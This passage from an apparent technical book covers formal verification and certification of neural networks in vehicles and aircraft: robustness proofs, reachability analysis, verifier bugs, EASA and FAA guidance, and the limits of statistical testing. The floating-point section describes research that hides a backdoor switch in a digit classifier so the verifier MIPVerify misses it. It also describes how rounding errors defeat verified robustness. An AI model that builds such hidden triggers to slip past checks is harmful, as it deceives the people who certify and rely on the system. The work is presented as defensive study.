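When engineers have a precise property, it is usually local robustness, which covers only inputs close to particular images. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the previous section, 66.04 per cent, represents 6,604 separate proofs, each about one test image. Expecting the same percentage for new photographs is a statistical estimate that depends on those photographs resembling the test images.

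The neighbourhoods covered by a robustness proof can exclude ordinary changes in a scene, such as dimmer light. Suppose a toy detector sees two pixels, a dark coat with brightness 0.2 and a pale wall behind it with brightness 0.6. It reports a pedestrian when the wall is brighter than the coat by more than 0.25. If each pixel can change by at most ε = 2/255, the difference can shrink from 0.4 to about 0.384 at worst, so the detector is provably robust to such changes. But if evening light reduces both pixels to 60 per cent of their former brightness, the difference falls to 0.24 and the detector no longer reports the pedestrian.

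A larger ε doesn't help. It would have to be at least 0.24 to include the evening image, but a neighbourhood of that size also contains images in which the coat and the wall are equally bright, so no detector could find the pedestrian. Small movements also require too large an ε. If the camera shifts by one pixel, the pixels along the edge of the coat change by 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.6, although a person would see the same picture.

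Semantic perturbations define the allowed inputs by real-world changes, such as dimming, rotation or a different position, instead of by pixel distance. For the toy detector, let X contain every image b·x₀ with b between 0.7 and 1. The difference is then 0.4b, which is at least 0.28, so the property holds for all these light levels. By the same calculation, the exact limit is b = 0.625, where the detector starts to fail.

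The verifier can treat the multiplication by b as an extra layer in front of the network, so that b is the only input. It can then split the range of b into small intervals and check each one, which would be impractical for thousands of pixels. Rotation and changes of viewpoint are harder to verify because their formulas are nonlinear, which forces the verifier to use looser bounds.

A semantic proof still starts from particular photographs, and it covers only changes that someone has described with a formula. For the brake, a proof about dimming would be more useful than one about changes of two brightness steps, but I wouldn't call it a proof about dusk, because real dusk also brings headlight glare and grainy images.

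### The world inside the proof

If engineers let E, the model of the environment, allow everything so that the proof leaves nothing out, the verifier will produce counterexamples from which they learn nothing about the design. For example, a pedestrian could step out five metres in front of a car that needs 14 metres to stop, and the verifier would report a collision even if the detector were perfect. Seshia and his colleagues make this point about other vehicles, whose possible behaviour is so broad that an accident could always happen.

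Engineers have to exclude some behaviour, and the proof holds only for what remains. For example, the condition Φ requires the pedestrian to be at least 25 metres away. This is a reasonable exclusion, but people do step out at five metres, and the proof doesn't cover those cases.

Probabilistic models let engineers assign probabilities where they have good data and leave everything else open. In a Markov decision process, a standard model of this kind, each step combines an unrestricted choice with a chance outcome, and the verifier looks for the choices that make a violation most likely. Suppose that between one and three in every 1,000 emergency stops happen on ice, that the brake fails only on ice, and that, within the terms of Φ, pedestrians may step out at any time. The verifier can then prove that at most three in 1,000 emergency stops end in a collision. This bound depends on the ice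 statistics, so a hard winter could make it false even if the proof contains no error.

Another approach is to identify the assumptions the proof needs and check them while the car drives. Seshia and his colleagues propose algorithms that find the weakest condition on the environment that still guarantees Φ. In the brake example, if the detector fires at once, the car travels 5.6 metres during the half-second delay and has 19.4 metres left to stop. It therefore needs a road that lets it slow by at least 3.2 metres per second every second. Sensors can estimate the grip, and the car can drive more slowly when the estimate falls below that figure.

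This works for grip because engineers know that grip matters and can measure it. Seshia and his colleagues warn that designers don't know all the variables that matter in a real environment, let alone have sensors for them. They report that researchers have extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

### From one decision to a whole journey

A property of a network usually concerns a single decision, but a vehicle makes thousands, and each one affects the network's next input. A steering network could pass every check on its individual outputs and still make the car weave because its corrections come slightly too late.

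Reachability analysis therefore treats the network together with the machine it controls, known as the plant. Engineers describe the plant with equations of the form

> ẋ = f(x, u),

where x is the state, such as position and speed, u is the network's output, and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The tool starts with a set of possible initial states and bounds the network's outputs over that set. It then uses the equations to enclose every state that the plant can reach before the network's next decision. This enclosure becomes the starting set for the next round. If no enclosure touches an unsafe state before the time limit, the system is safe for that period from every initial state in the set.

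The errors in these enclosures can grow quickly because they feed back into the calculation. For example, suppose a state x starts between −1 and 1, a network outputs u = −x, and the plant's next state is x + 0.5u. Each round halves x, so after ten rounds it lies within 0.001 of zero. Plain interval arithmetic treats u as independent of x, so the enclosure grows by half each round and spans about −58 to 58 after ten. Practical tools use shapes or polynomials that keep track of the dependence.

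*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 benchmarks. In the cruise control benchmark, the car in front brakes suddenly, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons must keep a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools proved that it does, each taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

A benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance shows how much the rest of the loop matters. An aircraft descends towards another one about 130 feet below it. Every second, one of nine small networks advises the pilot, and the two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart in height for ten seconds. The pilot can follow most advisories with a range of accelerations. The tools that tackled this benchmark simplified it by fixing how the pilot chooses:

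| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot takes the middle acceleration | Pilot takes the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 | Proved safe | Violation |
| 25.5 | Violation | Violation |
| 28.5 | Violation | Violation |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks are safe with one pilot and unsafe with the other, which no check of the networks alone could reveal. The last two rows show that not every violation is the network's fault. The benchmark limits the pilot's acceleration to a third of gravity. At 25.5 feet per second, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other comes within 100 feet of it after two seconds even if it pulls up at that limit from the start, so better advice could not have prevented the violation.

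Timing assumptions can also change the result. In a benchmark where a network controls a pendulum, three tools proved the property for a network that acts at fixed intervals. The fourth, immrax, models the network as acting continuously and found a violation.

Verification quickly becomes difficult as problems grow. For a drone with 12 state variables, the tool CORA proved in 33 seconds that the drone reaches its target altitude and stays there. CROWN-Reach needed almost 58 minutes and split the initial states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only for a range of initial states 100 times narrower in each direction. No tool solved a spacecraft-docking benchmark, although simulations suggest that its controller works. Training a network on whole sets of states instead of single points can make verification faster. CORA verified a robot navigation network trained this way in 2.3 seconds,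 compared with 412 seconds for an ordinary one.

According to Sasaki and colleagues, none of the controllers has more than about a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs. None of them works from a camera image. To analyse the brake in this way, engineers would need equations for how a street scene becomes an image. They can avoid this by leaving out the camera and detector, assuming instead that the detector fires by the ninth image, as the requirement derived earlier demands, and proving that the rest of the car is safe. Somebody must then show by other means that the detector meets the requirement.

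### The network on the chip

Most verifiers analyse a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each step. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 2⁶⁰ gives 2⁶⁰, so (2⁶⁰ + 1) − 2⁶⁰ is 0, while (2⁶⁰ − 2⁶⁰) + 1 is 1. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions, which can differ between two chips that run the same network.

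In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They used one classifier for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, with 32 provably robust images for each. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, and had the verifier find the point nearest to a violation. Then they altered that point's pixels at random, by at most 0.0000002 at a time, looking for an image on which rounding errors changed the network's answer. They tested five standard ways of running each network on ordinary processors and graphics cards. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image within the supposedly safe distance that changed the answer. One fast method of calculation accounted for 32 of the 82.

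These images lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so such failures probably seldom happen by accident. Jia and Rinard reject the workaround of verifying a radius of 0.1 and promising only 0.09999, because it gives no guarantee and an attacker who designs the network can magnify the rounding errors.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed that a malicious designer can hide a flaw in a network from the verifier MIPVerify. They built a neuron that adds a huge number, subtracts it again and adds 1. The running network did this in an order that gave 1, but the software inside MIPVerify computed 0. They used the neuron as a hidden switch in a network that reads digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network shifts its answer to the next digit, so that a 3 becomes a 4. MIPVerify reported that an attacker could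 cause errors on 4.38 per cent of the test images, the same as for the original network, when the true figure was 100 per cent.

Zombori and colleagues defend against this by changing every weight at random by about one part in a billion. This left the network's accuracy at 98.11 per cent but disrupted the exact cancellation that the switch relied on. In about half of cases, the change permanently disables the switch. In a network where the switch still worked, MIPVerify now found the problem for 98.3 per cent of the test images. The defence targets this one trick, and they expect others exist.

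That switch would not have misled a verifier that allowed for its own rounding errors. But *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites Szász and colleagues (2025), who argue that even a sound proof about the real-valued network may not hold for the deployed network. A designer can build a classifier that behaves well in exact arithmetic and on most machines, but swaps its two classes on a machine that adds in a particular order or rounds differently. A verifier can analyse the exact network without error and still miss this, because the swap happens only on such machines.

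The remedies all tie the proof more closely to the machine. A verifier can widen its bounds to cover every rounding error of one specified implementation, but the proof no longer applies if the manufacturer switches to a faster routine. Jia and Rinard also describe networks whose values must lie on a coarse grid. If the grid spacing is larger than any rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest grid point removes the error, so the verifier and the chip get the same result. Researchers have done much less work on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

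The network in the proof can differ from the one in the car in other ways besides rounding. Engineers usually export a network from the program that trained it into another format for the verifier. George and colleagues point out that the two versions may then treat the edges of an image or the scaling of its pixels differently. The proof can therefore be correct for the exported version without covering the one the car runs.

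### Wrong answers from verifiers

The verifier may also have an ordinary bug. A competition between verifiers may not reveal it, because the organisers, including Kaulen and colleagues, generally don't know the right answers in advance.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of tasks with known answers for testing verifiers. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and right answers everywhere around them. The networks contained 206 of these planted counterexamples, and a strong automated search had failed to find any of them. Any verifier that claimed to have proved a network correct throughout a region containing one of these points had to be wrong.

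Three established tools made errors. A 2023 version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, gave false proofs for 29 of the 206, and α,β-CROWN gave up to ten, depending on how it split the problem. NeuralSAT made errors on the same networks as α,β-CROWN because both relied on a software library that wrongly assumed two settings of an averaging layer were always equal. The library's developers fixed the bug once they had the test cases. This weakens the common argument that verifiers can be trusted when they agree, since they may share a mistake.

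Verifying the verifier would remove such doubts, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this close to infeasible for a mature tool. Checking each proof separately is much easier. For Marabou, the checks rely on the Farkas lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can always multiply them by suitable numbers and add them to get an obvious contradiction. In the two-unit network from the previous section, the branch where both sums are positive has y = 2x₁ and x₁ ≤ 1. Doubling the inequality gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. Once the verifier has found the multiplier 2, the checker only has to multiply and add. The checker repeats this for every branch and confirms that the branches cover all cases.

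In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), researchers made Marabou produce such proofs and examined 113 properties that it had reported as proved. The checker rejected the proofs of 77 individual branches, revealing errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Marabou's final answers were still correct, so the errors were only in its reasoning.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker whose developers proved that its core is sound. They wrote it in Imandra, a language in which programmers can also prove properties of their code, and it uses exact arithmetic. They tested it on proofs from the verifier Marabou for 90 properties of a robot's navigation network, and it accepted all of them. Many other verifiers, including newer ones that give probabilistic guarantees, produce no proofs for a checker to examine.

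An accepted proof still concerns the network in the checker's input file, which may differ from the network that is run. TorchLean is meant to prevent this mismatch by using a single definition of the network for running it, analysing it and checking proofs about it. The definition is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and can use either exact or rounded numbers. The proof does not cover the fast routines for graphics cards, which George and colleagues mark as interfaces whose correctness the user has to assume.

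## What does aviation certification ask of a learned component?

Aviation authorities have approved safety-critical software since the 1980s, mostly without mathematical proofs. They look for evidence that the developers followed a disciplined process, and require more evidence when a failure would do more harm. For a neural network, some of that evidence cannot exist, and some is so easy to produce that a reviewer learns almost nothing from it.

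### From hazards to assurance levels

The certification process starts with a functional hazard assessment of the aircraft, before anyone considers software. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, the ways each can fail and how severe the effects would be. The severity determines how rare the failure must be and the development assurance level of the parts involved, which runs from A, the strictest, to E, for parts whose failure doesn't affect safety.

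| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew close to its limits | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or a much higher workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D |

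Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, use the example of an aircraft that lands itself. A wrong pitch angle would be catastrophic, so the function that supplies it needs Level A. They class a missed runway as a major failure, so the neural network that finds the runway in camera images needs only Level C, and they allow it one miss in 10,000 approaches. They rate a miss no higher than major because the network doesn't operate the controls and other systems limit and monitor its output. If the network could also report a runway where there is none, engineers would rate that failure separately, and the more severe of the two ratings would set the network's level.

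Engineers can measure how often a pump wears out, but a programming mistake is present from the first flight and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. EASA explained in a reply to Airbus that, for development errors, it translates the safety objective into a level of confidence in the development process. Level A therefore means that the developers followed the strictest process, and nobody has measured whether the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

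### Requirements, code and tests under DO-178C

For software, DO-178C describes that process. The American standards body RTCA published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. American and European authorities accept it as a way to show compliance, though it has no legal force of its own. It has 71 objectives for Level A software and 26 for Level D.

Developers first write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They refine these into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to work from, and then write the code. Reviewers check each step, and testers derive their tests from the requirements. As Durand and colleagues explain, developers must be able to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check it and the results of those tests. Tracing from the code back to the requirements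 exposes code that no requirement calls for.

Suppose a landing system must sound an alert when the runway is in view and either the aircraft is below 500 feet or the crew has requested alerts. The program contains one decision:

> if runway_in_view and (below_500 or requested): sound the alert

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests execute. Code that no test executes indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that should not be there. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement, and here a single test that sounds the alert does so. Level B also requires the tests to produce both outcomes of every decision, so the testers need a second test in which the alert stays silent.

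Level A adds a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough for this alert. In the first, the runway is in view, the aircraft is at 400 feet and the crew has not requested alerts, so the alert should sound. It should be silent in the second test, where only the runway disappears from view, and in the third, where only the height changes, to 600 feet. In the fourth, the aircraft is still at 600 feet with the runway in view, but the crew requests alerts, so the alert should sound. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the code would fail the first test.

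### Formal methods under DO-333

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, lets developers use formal analysis for some objectives that they would otherwise meet through reviews or tests. For example, they could prove that the alert code meets its low-level requirement for every possible input and skip the corresponding tests. They must write the property in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, explain why the method is sound, and justify every assumption behind the proof.

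When a proof replaces tests, there are no test runs from which to measure coverage. DO-333 instead requires developers to show that the proof covers each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, that data doesn't flow between parts of the program in unintended ways, and that no dead code remains. They must still run some tests on the aircraft's own computer, because a proof about a program doesn't show that the program works on that hardware.

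A proof under DO-333 is one part of the evidence needed for certification. It also depends on a requirement stated precisely enough to prove, which learned components often lack.

### Where a neural network breaks the scheme

Traceability is the first certification requirement that a learned component fails to meet. In a conventional controller, an engineer can trace a number in the code to a physical law or a requirement. Durand and colleagues note that a network's weights have no such source, and that nobody can trace the effect of one weight among millions on the output. Tracing the weights to requirements has to start with the training data.

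Structural coverage fails for a neural network because it is too easy to achieve. The small network from the earlier section computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and adds them. A programmer can write this as a loop that calculates each sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative. For x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the sums are 1 and −1, so this one test executes every statement and produces both outcomes of the decision. Since that decision has only one condition, the test satisfies even the Level A criterion.

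A network with millions of weights can run on the same loop. Even if someone replaced all the weights with random numbers, one test would almost certainly still give full code coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer likewise point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. Testers could instead try to cover every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, but even a small collision-avoidance network has far too many combinations to test.

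DO-178C still works for the loop itself, which is ordinary code. The missing evidence concerns the weights.

### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA set out its answer in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that share work with people under human oversight (Level 2). These numbered levels describe how much authority the AI has and are separate from the lettered assurance levels.

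Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, working down from requirements to detailed design and code, then up through tests of larger and larger parts. For learned components, EASA uses two Vs side by side, which form a W. The first runs from the requirements through data and training to a verified model. In the second, engineers implement that model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. The process covers the network and the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs.

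The applicant, the company seeking approval, first describes the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the component is meant to work in. For the runway detector, its parameters could include distance, visibility, the height of the sun and blur from a vibrating camera. This domain can be narrower than the aircraft's own. If the aircraft may fly in fog but the network is only meant for clear air, the requirements must include detecting when conditions fall outside the network's domain. Specialists then review whether the parameters and their ranges are correct and complete.

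### Data in place of low-level requirements

Training data plays much of the role of low-level requirements, so EASA asks applicants to specify and check it in similar detail. They must record each item's source and any changes they made to it, set labelling rules, and check the labels. They then divide the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for the final evaluation. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data with the other two. If the team changes the data or the training after seeing the test results, it may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

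The data must also be complete, meaning it includes all the relevant conditions, and representative, meaning it includes them in the right proportions. To check completeness, an applicant can divide the range of each parameter into intervals and count the examples in every combination. With five parameters and ten intervals each, there are 100,000 combinations, so ten images of each would require a million. EASA also asks applicants to evaluate performance for every pair of parameters, which gives only 1,000 combinations here. But a detector could pass a check on pairs and still fail when low sun, blur and haze occur together.

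Counting works only for parameters that someone has listed. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every background that might appear in an image. It suggests using a "distribution discriminator", a program that estimates how likely a set of data is to come from the intended domain. MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, concluded that judging completeness takes several methods and usually a lot of expert work. This evidence is therefore less objective than a coverage figure for ordinary code.

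### Training and generalisation

Applicants must fix the network's weights before it enters service, because EASA does not yet accept systems that keep learning in operation. They must document the training and show that they can reproduce it. They must also analyse whether the learning algorithm is stable, for instance by replacing some of the data or starting from different random weights. If these small changes produce networks that behave very differently, the result depends too much on chance.

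Many image networks start from a model that another company has trained. An applicant may use such a model, but must compare its original purpose and domain with the new ones and deactivate any functions that the aircraft won't use. A programmer can easily disconnect a separate output, but it is much harder to remove an ability that shares weights with those the aircraft needs.

Generalisation means performing well on data that the network did not see in training. EASA asks for a quantified bound on the generalisation gap, G, which is the difference between the error rate on the training data and the error rate in operation. The bound has the form

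> P(G < ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the largest gap the applicant tolerates and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails because of an unlucky data set. One classical result gives

> ε = √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

Here N is the number of training examples and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many different patterns this type of model can fit.

With a million images, δ = 0.001 and d = 10,000 (a low value for an image network), ε is about 0.23. A detector that errs on 1 per cent of its training images could then err on up to 24 per cent of images in operation without contradicting the bound. To reduce ε to 0.0001, the applicant would need about 22 trillion images. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for large networks. For now, applicants can derive a bound from test results instead, but this requires a large test set as well as the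 training data.

Verification of the trained model also covers its stability and robustness. In EASA's usage, stability concerns disturbances that the applicant expects in normal operation, such as sensor noise, and the evidence must cover the whole operational design domain. Robustness concerns adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs designed to cause errors.

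### Is the deployed model the trained model?

The second V begins when the applicant freezes the trained network. Engineers remove the parts needed only for training, convert the file to another format and adapt it to the aircraft's processor, perhaps by using numbers with fewer digits. If an adaptation changes how the model behaves or performs, they must return to the training stage and verify the model again there.

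The applicant decides in advance how far the deployed model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and the detector reports a runway when its score exceeds 0.5. If the trained model gives a score of 0.505 and the deployed model gives 0.497 for the same input, the difference is within tolerance, yet only the trained model reports a runway. The applicant must therefore take the decision threshold into account when setting the tolerance.

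EASA then requires the applicant to do the following:

- show that conversion and adaptation have not harmed the properties that the model must keep;
- assess any differences between the computers used for training and for verification;
- run the test set again on the deployed model and explain any change in the results;
- repeat the checks of stability and robustness;
- test the model against its requirements on the intended computer, including with the real sensors.

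EASA expects existing guidance to cover the software and several kinds of chip, but says graphics processors need new guidance because their timing and internal interference are hard to predict.

Finally, the applicant checks the verification itself, including whether the tests cover every requirement and whether the data sets still match the domain. If evidence on learning or explainability is still incomplete, the applicant can add protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup. EASA doesn't accept such protection as a way to make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

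### What a formal proof could contribute

EASA's paper mentions formal methods in two main places, one of which is the check that the deployed model keeps the trained model's properties. EASA expects this check to need specific verification methods, such as formal ones. A proof could compare the two versions on every input in a range.

The other is robustness, where EASA calls formal methods promising but limited, in the current state of research, to local evaluations. EASA suggests using them to search for inputs that the network gets wrong, then adding these to the training data. This helps improve the network even if the verifier never completes a proof.

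| Objective | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed model keeps the trained model's properties | That outputs differ by no more than the tolerance for all inputs in a range | Whether the proof models the processor correctly |
| Robustness in adverse conditions | That no disturbance of a defined kind changes the answer for a given image | Snow, fog and other conditions that no formula captures well |
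| Stability across the domain | The whole domain for some networks with few inputs; small regions around chosen images for camera networks | Most of the domain for camera networks |
| Generalisation | That the bound follows from its assumptions | Whether the data came from the same conditions as future flights |
| Data quality | Little beyond simple facts, such as that two sets have no file in common | Whether labels are right and important conditions are present |
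| Human factors | Very little | How pilots use the system, notice its errors and recover |

Checking a system against EASA's human-factors objectives requires observing people. EASA asks that the system help users detect their mistakes and tell them when it fails. Applicants must also assess whether pilots or controllers could lose skills by relying on it. A proof could show that a warning appears within half a second, but trials with pilots are needed to show whether they notice and understand it.

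### European rules and the joint standard

The concept papers are guidance, not law, but EASA already applies the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design. Applicants can include components trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) up to Level C, and components trained on unlabelled data (unsupervised learning) up to Level D. EASA says it excludes Levels A and B because there is little operating experience with the guidance and some of the hardest objectives still lack an agreed method of compliance. Applicants also can't justify a lower level for a part inside the learned component by citing the design around it.

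EASA is preparing a binding framework. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or work with people. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to the comments. It plans a second proposal that applies the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

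In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also explores Level 3 systems, where the human user may be remote or absent. Covering these systems in the guidance doesn't mean that EASA is ready to approve them.

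EUROCAE and the American engineering association SAE are writing a standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is meant to serve both authorities, as DO-178C does for ordinary software. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. When the committee presented SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the target was June 2026, and a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments.

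The draft also uses the W-shaped process and learning assurance. Its first edition covers only supervised learning that ends before deployment, at Level C or below, and leaves out information security and human factors. A company that follows it would still need other evidence for much of what EASA asks for.

### The FAA and the first agreed method

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its 2024 roadmap keeps existing methods wherever they work and starts with less critical functions. It distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. Initial approvals will cover only learned AI. When a project raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant settle it in a document called an issue paper.

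Collins Aerospace, an American equipment maker, took this route with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at Level D. Collins described the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and its test results. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can show compliance.

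Level D is much easier than Level C. DO-178C requires neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage at Level D, so a neural network avoids the two problems described above. The agreement shows that a learned component can fit into the existing system at that level, but not that the same approach would work for the runway detector.

The FAA approved a method of compliance, which is a step before certifying a product. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities lists its proposals, guidance and research but names no approved system. The European guidance and the draft standard allow learned components up to Level C, but the highest level for which Bezzecchi and colleagues report an agreed method on a real function is Level D. Neither authority has an accepted general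 route for learned components at Levels A and B.

### Does a careful process make a safe network?

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on the development process rather than on the deployed network. A team can document every data set, hold every review and still train a network that misses runways at dusk. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics, such as the network's expected error, the confidence in that estimate and the network's sensitivity to changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

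Durand and colleagues go further and argue that the finished model and a separate certification data set are enough, provided the developers have never seen that data. An authority could then judge a network much as it judges hardware, without examining how the developers trained it.

SAE International and EUROCAE reply that their draft already takes a performance-based approach. Developers derive performance requirements from the whole system's needs, and the hazard assessment keeps the most critical functions outside the standard's scope. EASA's objectives also include direct tests of the deployed model, in addition to paperwork.

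Process records are also needed to interpret the tests. If test images have leaked into the training data, the network may score well because it has memorised them, and an examiner who sees only the finished network and its score may not notice. Durand and colleagues accept this, since they want a separate quality team to guard the certification data and keep records of it. The dispute is mainly about how much of the training history an authority needs beyond those records.

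The FAA's concern still applies more strongly to neural networks than to ordinary software. Decades of flights support the belief that software developed under DO-178C and its predecessors is safe enough, but learned components have no such record. A good development process is therefore weaker evidence that a network will perform safely. Tests of the finished network provide more direct evidence, but no feasible number of them could confirm that it fails at most once in a billion flight hours.

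## How much can testing show?

Suppose the emergency brake completes 3,000 test runs without a failure. A short calculation shows what we can claim about the brake's failure rate from that record, and how many tests a stronger claim would need.

### Tests without a failure

Let p be the probability of a failure in a single test. If the tests are independent, n tests in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). A system that fails at rate p or worse can therefore pass all n tests by luck, but only with a probability of at most e^(−pn). Engineers decide how much luck they will tolerate, call that probability δ, and solve for n:

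> n = ln(1/δ)/p.

If a system passes about ln(1/δ)/p independent tests without a failure, testers can claim a failure rate below p with confidence 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Claiming a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does.

A claim made with 95 per cent confidence can have less than a 95 per cent chance of being true. Suppose suppliers submit 100 detectors, of which 10 are perfect and 90 fail once in 1,000 tests on average. If each is tested 3,000 times, all 10 perfect detectors will pass without a failure, but so will about 4 or 5 of the others. Almost a third of the detectors that pass will be bad, because most of those submitted were bad.

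### A billion hours

By the same formula, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that a system meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Running day and night, one system would take about 340,000 years to log those hours, and 1,000 copies would take about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli made the classic version of this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and even running 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years.

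Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system seldom handles inputs. If it handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing time would fall to about 16 months. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so tests at that speed would save no time.

Engineers could instead fix each fault they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs and estimated that finding just the last fault before reaching the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

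Redundancy doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the system follows the majority. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if they fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably not reveal it, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate more than 300-fold. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Two neural networks trained on similar images could easily share mistakes too.

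According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

Road deaths are much more frequent than one per billion hours, but still too rare for ordinary test drives. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to match American drivers of 2013. All their figures use 95 per cent confidence:

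| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent better than the human one, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

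A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would still have to cover the same distance. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, and those of its successor, Waymo, had driven more than 20 million by 2020, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. A company can therefore collect meaningful evidence about crashes long before it has much evidence about deaths. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test drives alone can't show that a car is safe before it goes on sale.

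### When the assumptions fail

The formula requires tests drawn from the conditions of use. Suppose the brake's detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 at dusk. If dusk makes up 1 per cent of the tests, the measured miss rate is about 1 in 5,000. If drivers do a fifth of their driving at dusk, the real rate is about 1 in 480. The test results were all correct, but too few of them came from dusk to predict the miss rate in use.

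The tests must also be independent. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 3,000 images in five minutes, but they may show only a few people on one street. Those images provide far less evidence than 3,000 separate encounters.

Even with a representative sample, a test can miss a systematic failure in a rare case. If one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses every wheelchair user and nobody else has a miss rate of 1 in 2,000. It meets a target of 1 in 1,000 and will often pass a test of 3,000 encounters. Testers can include extra wheelchair users and weight the results to match their actual share of pedestrians, but they must first identify wheelchair users as a group to test.

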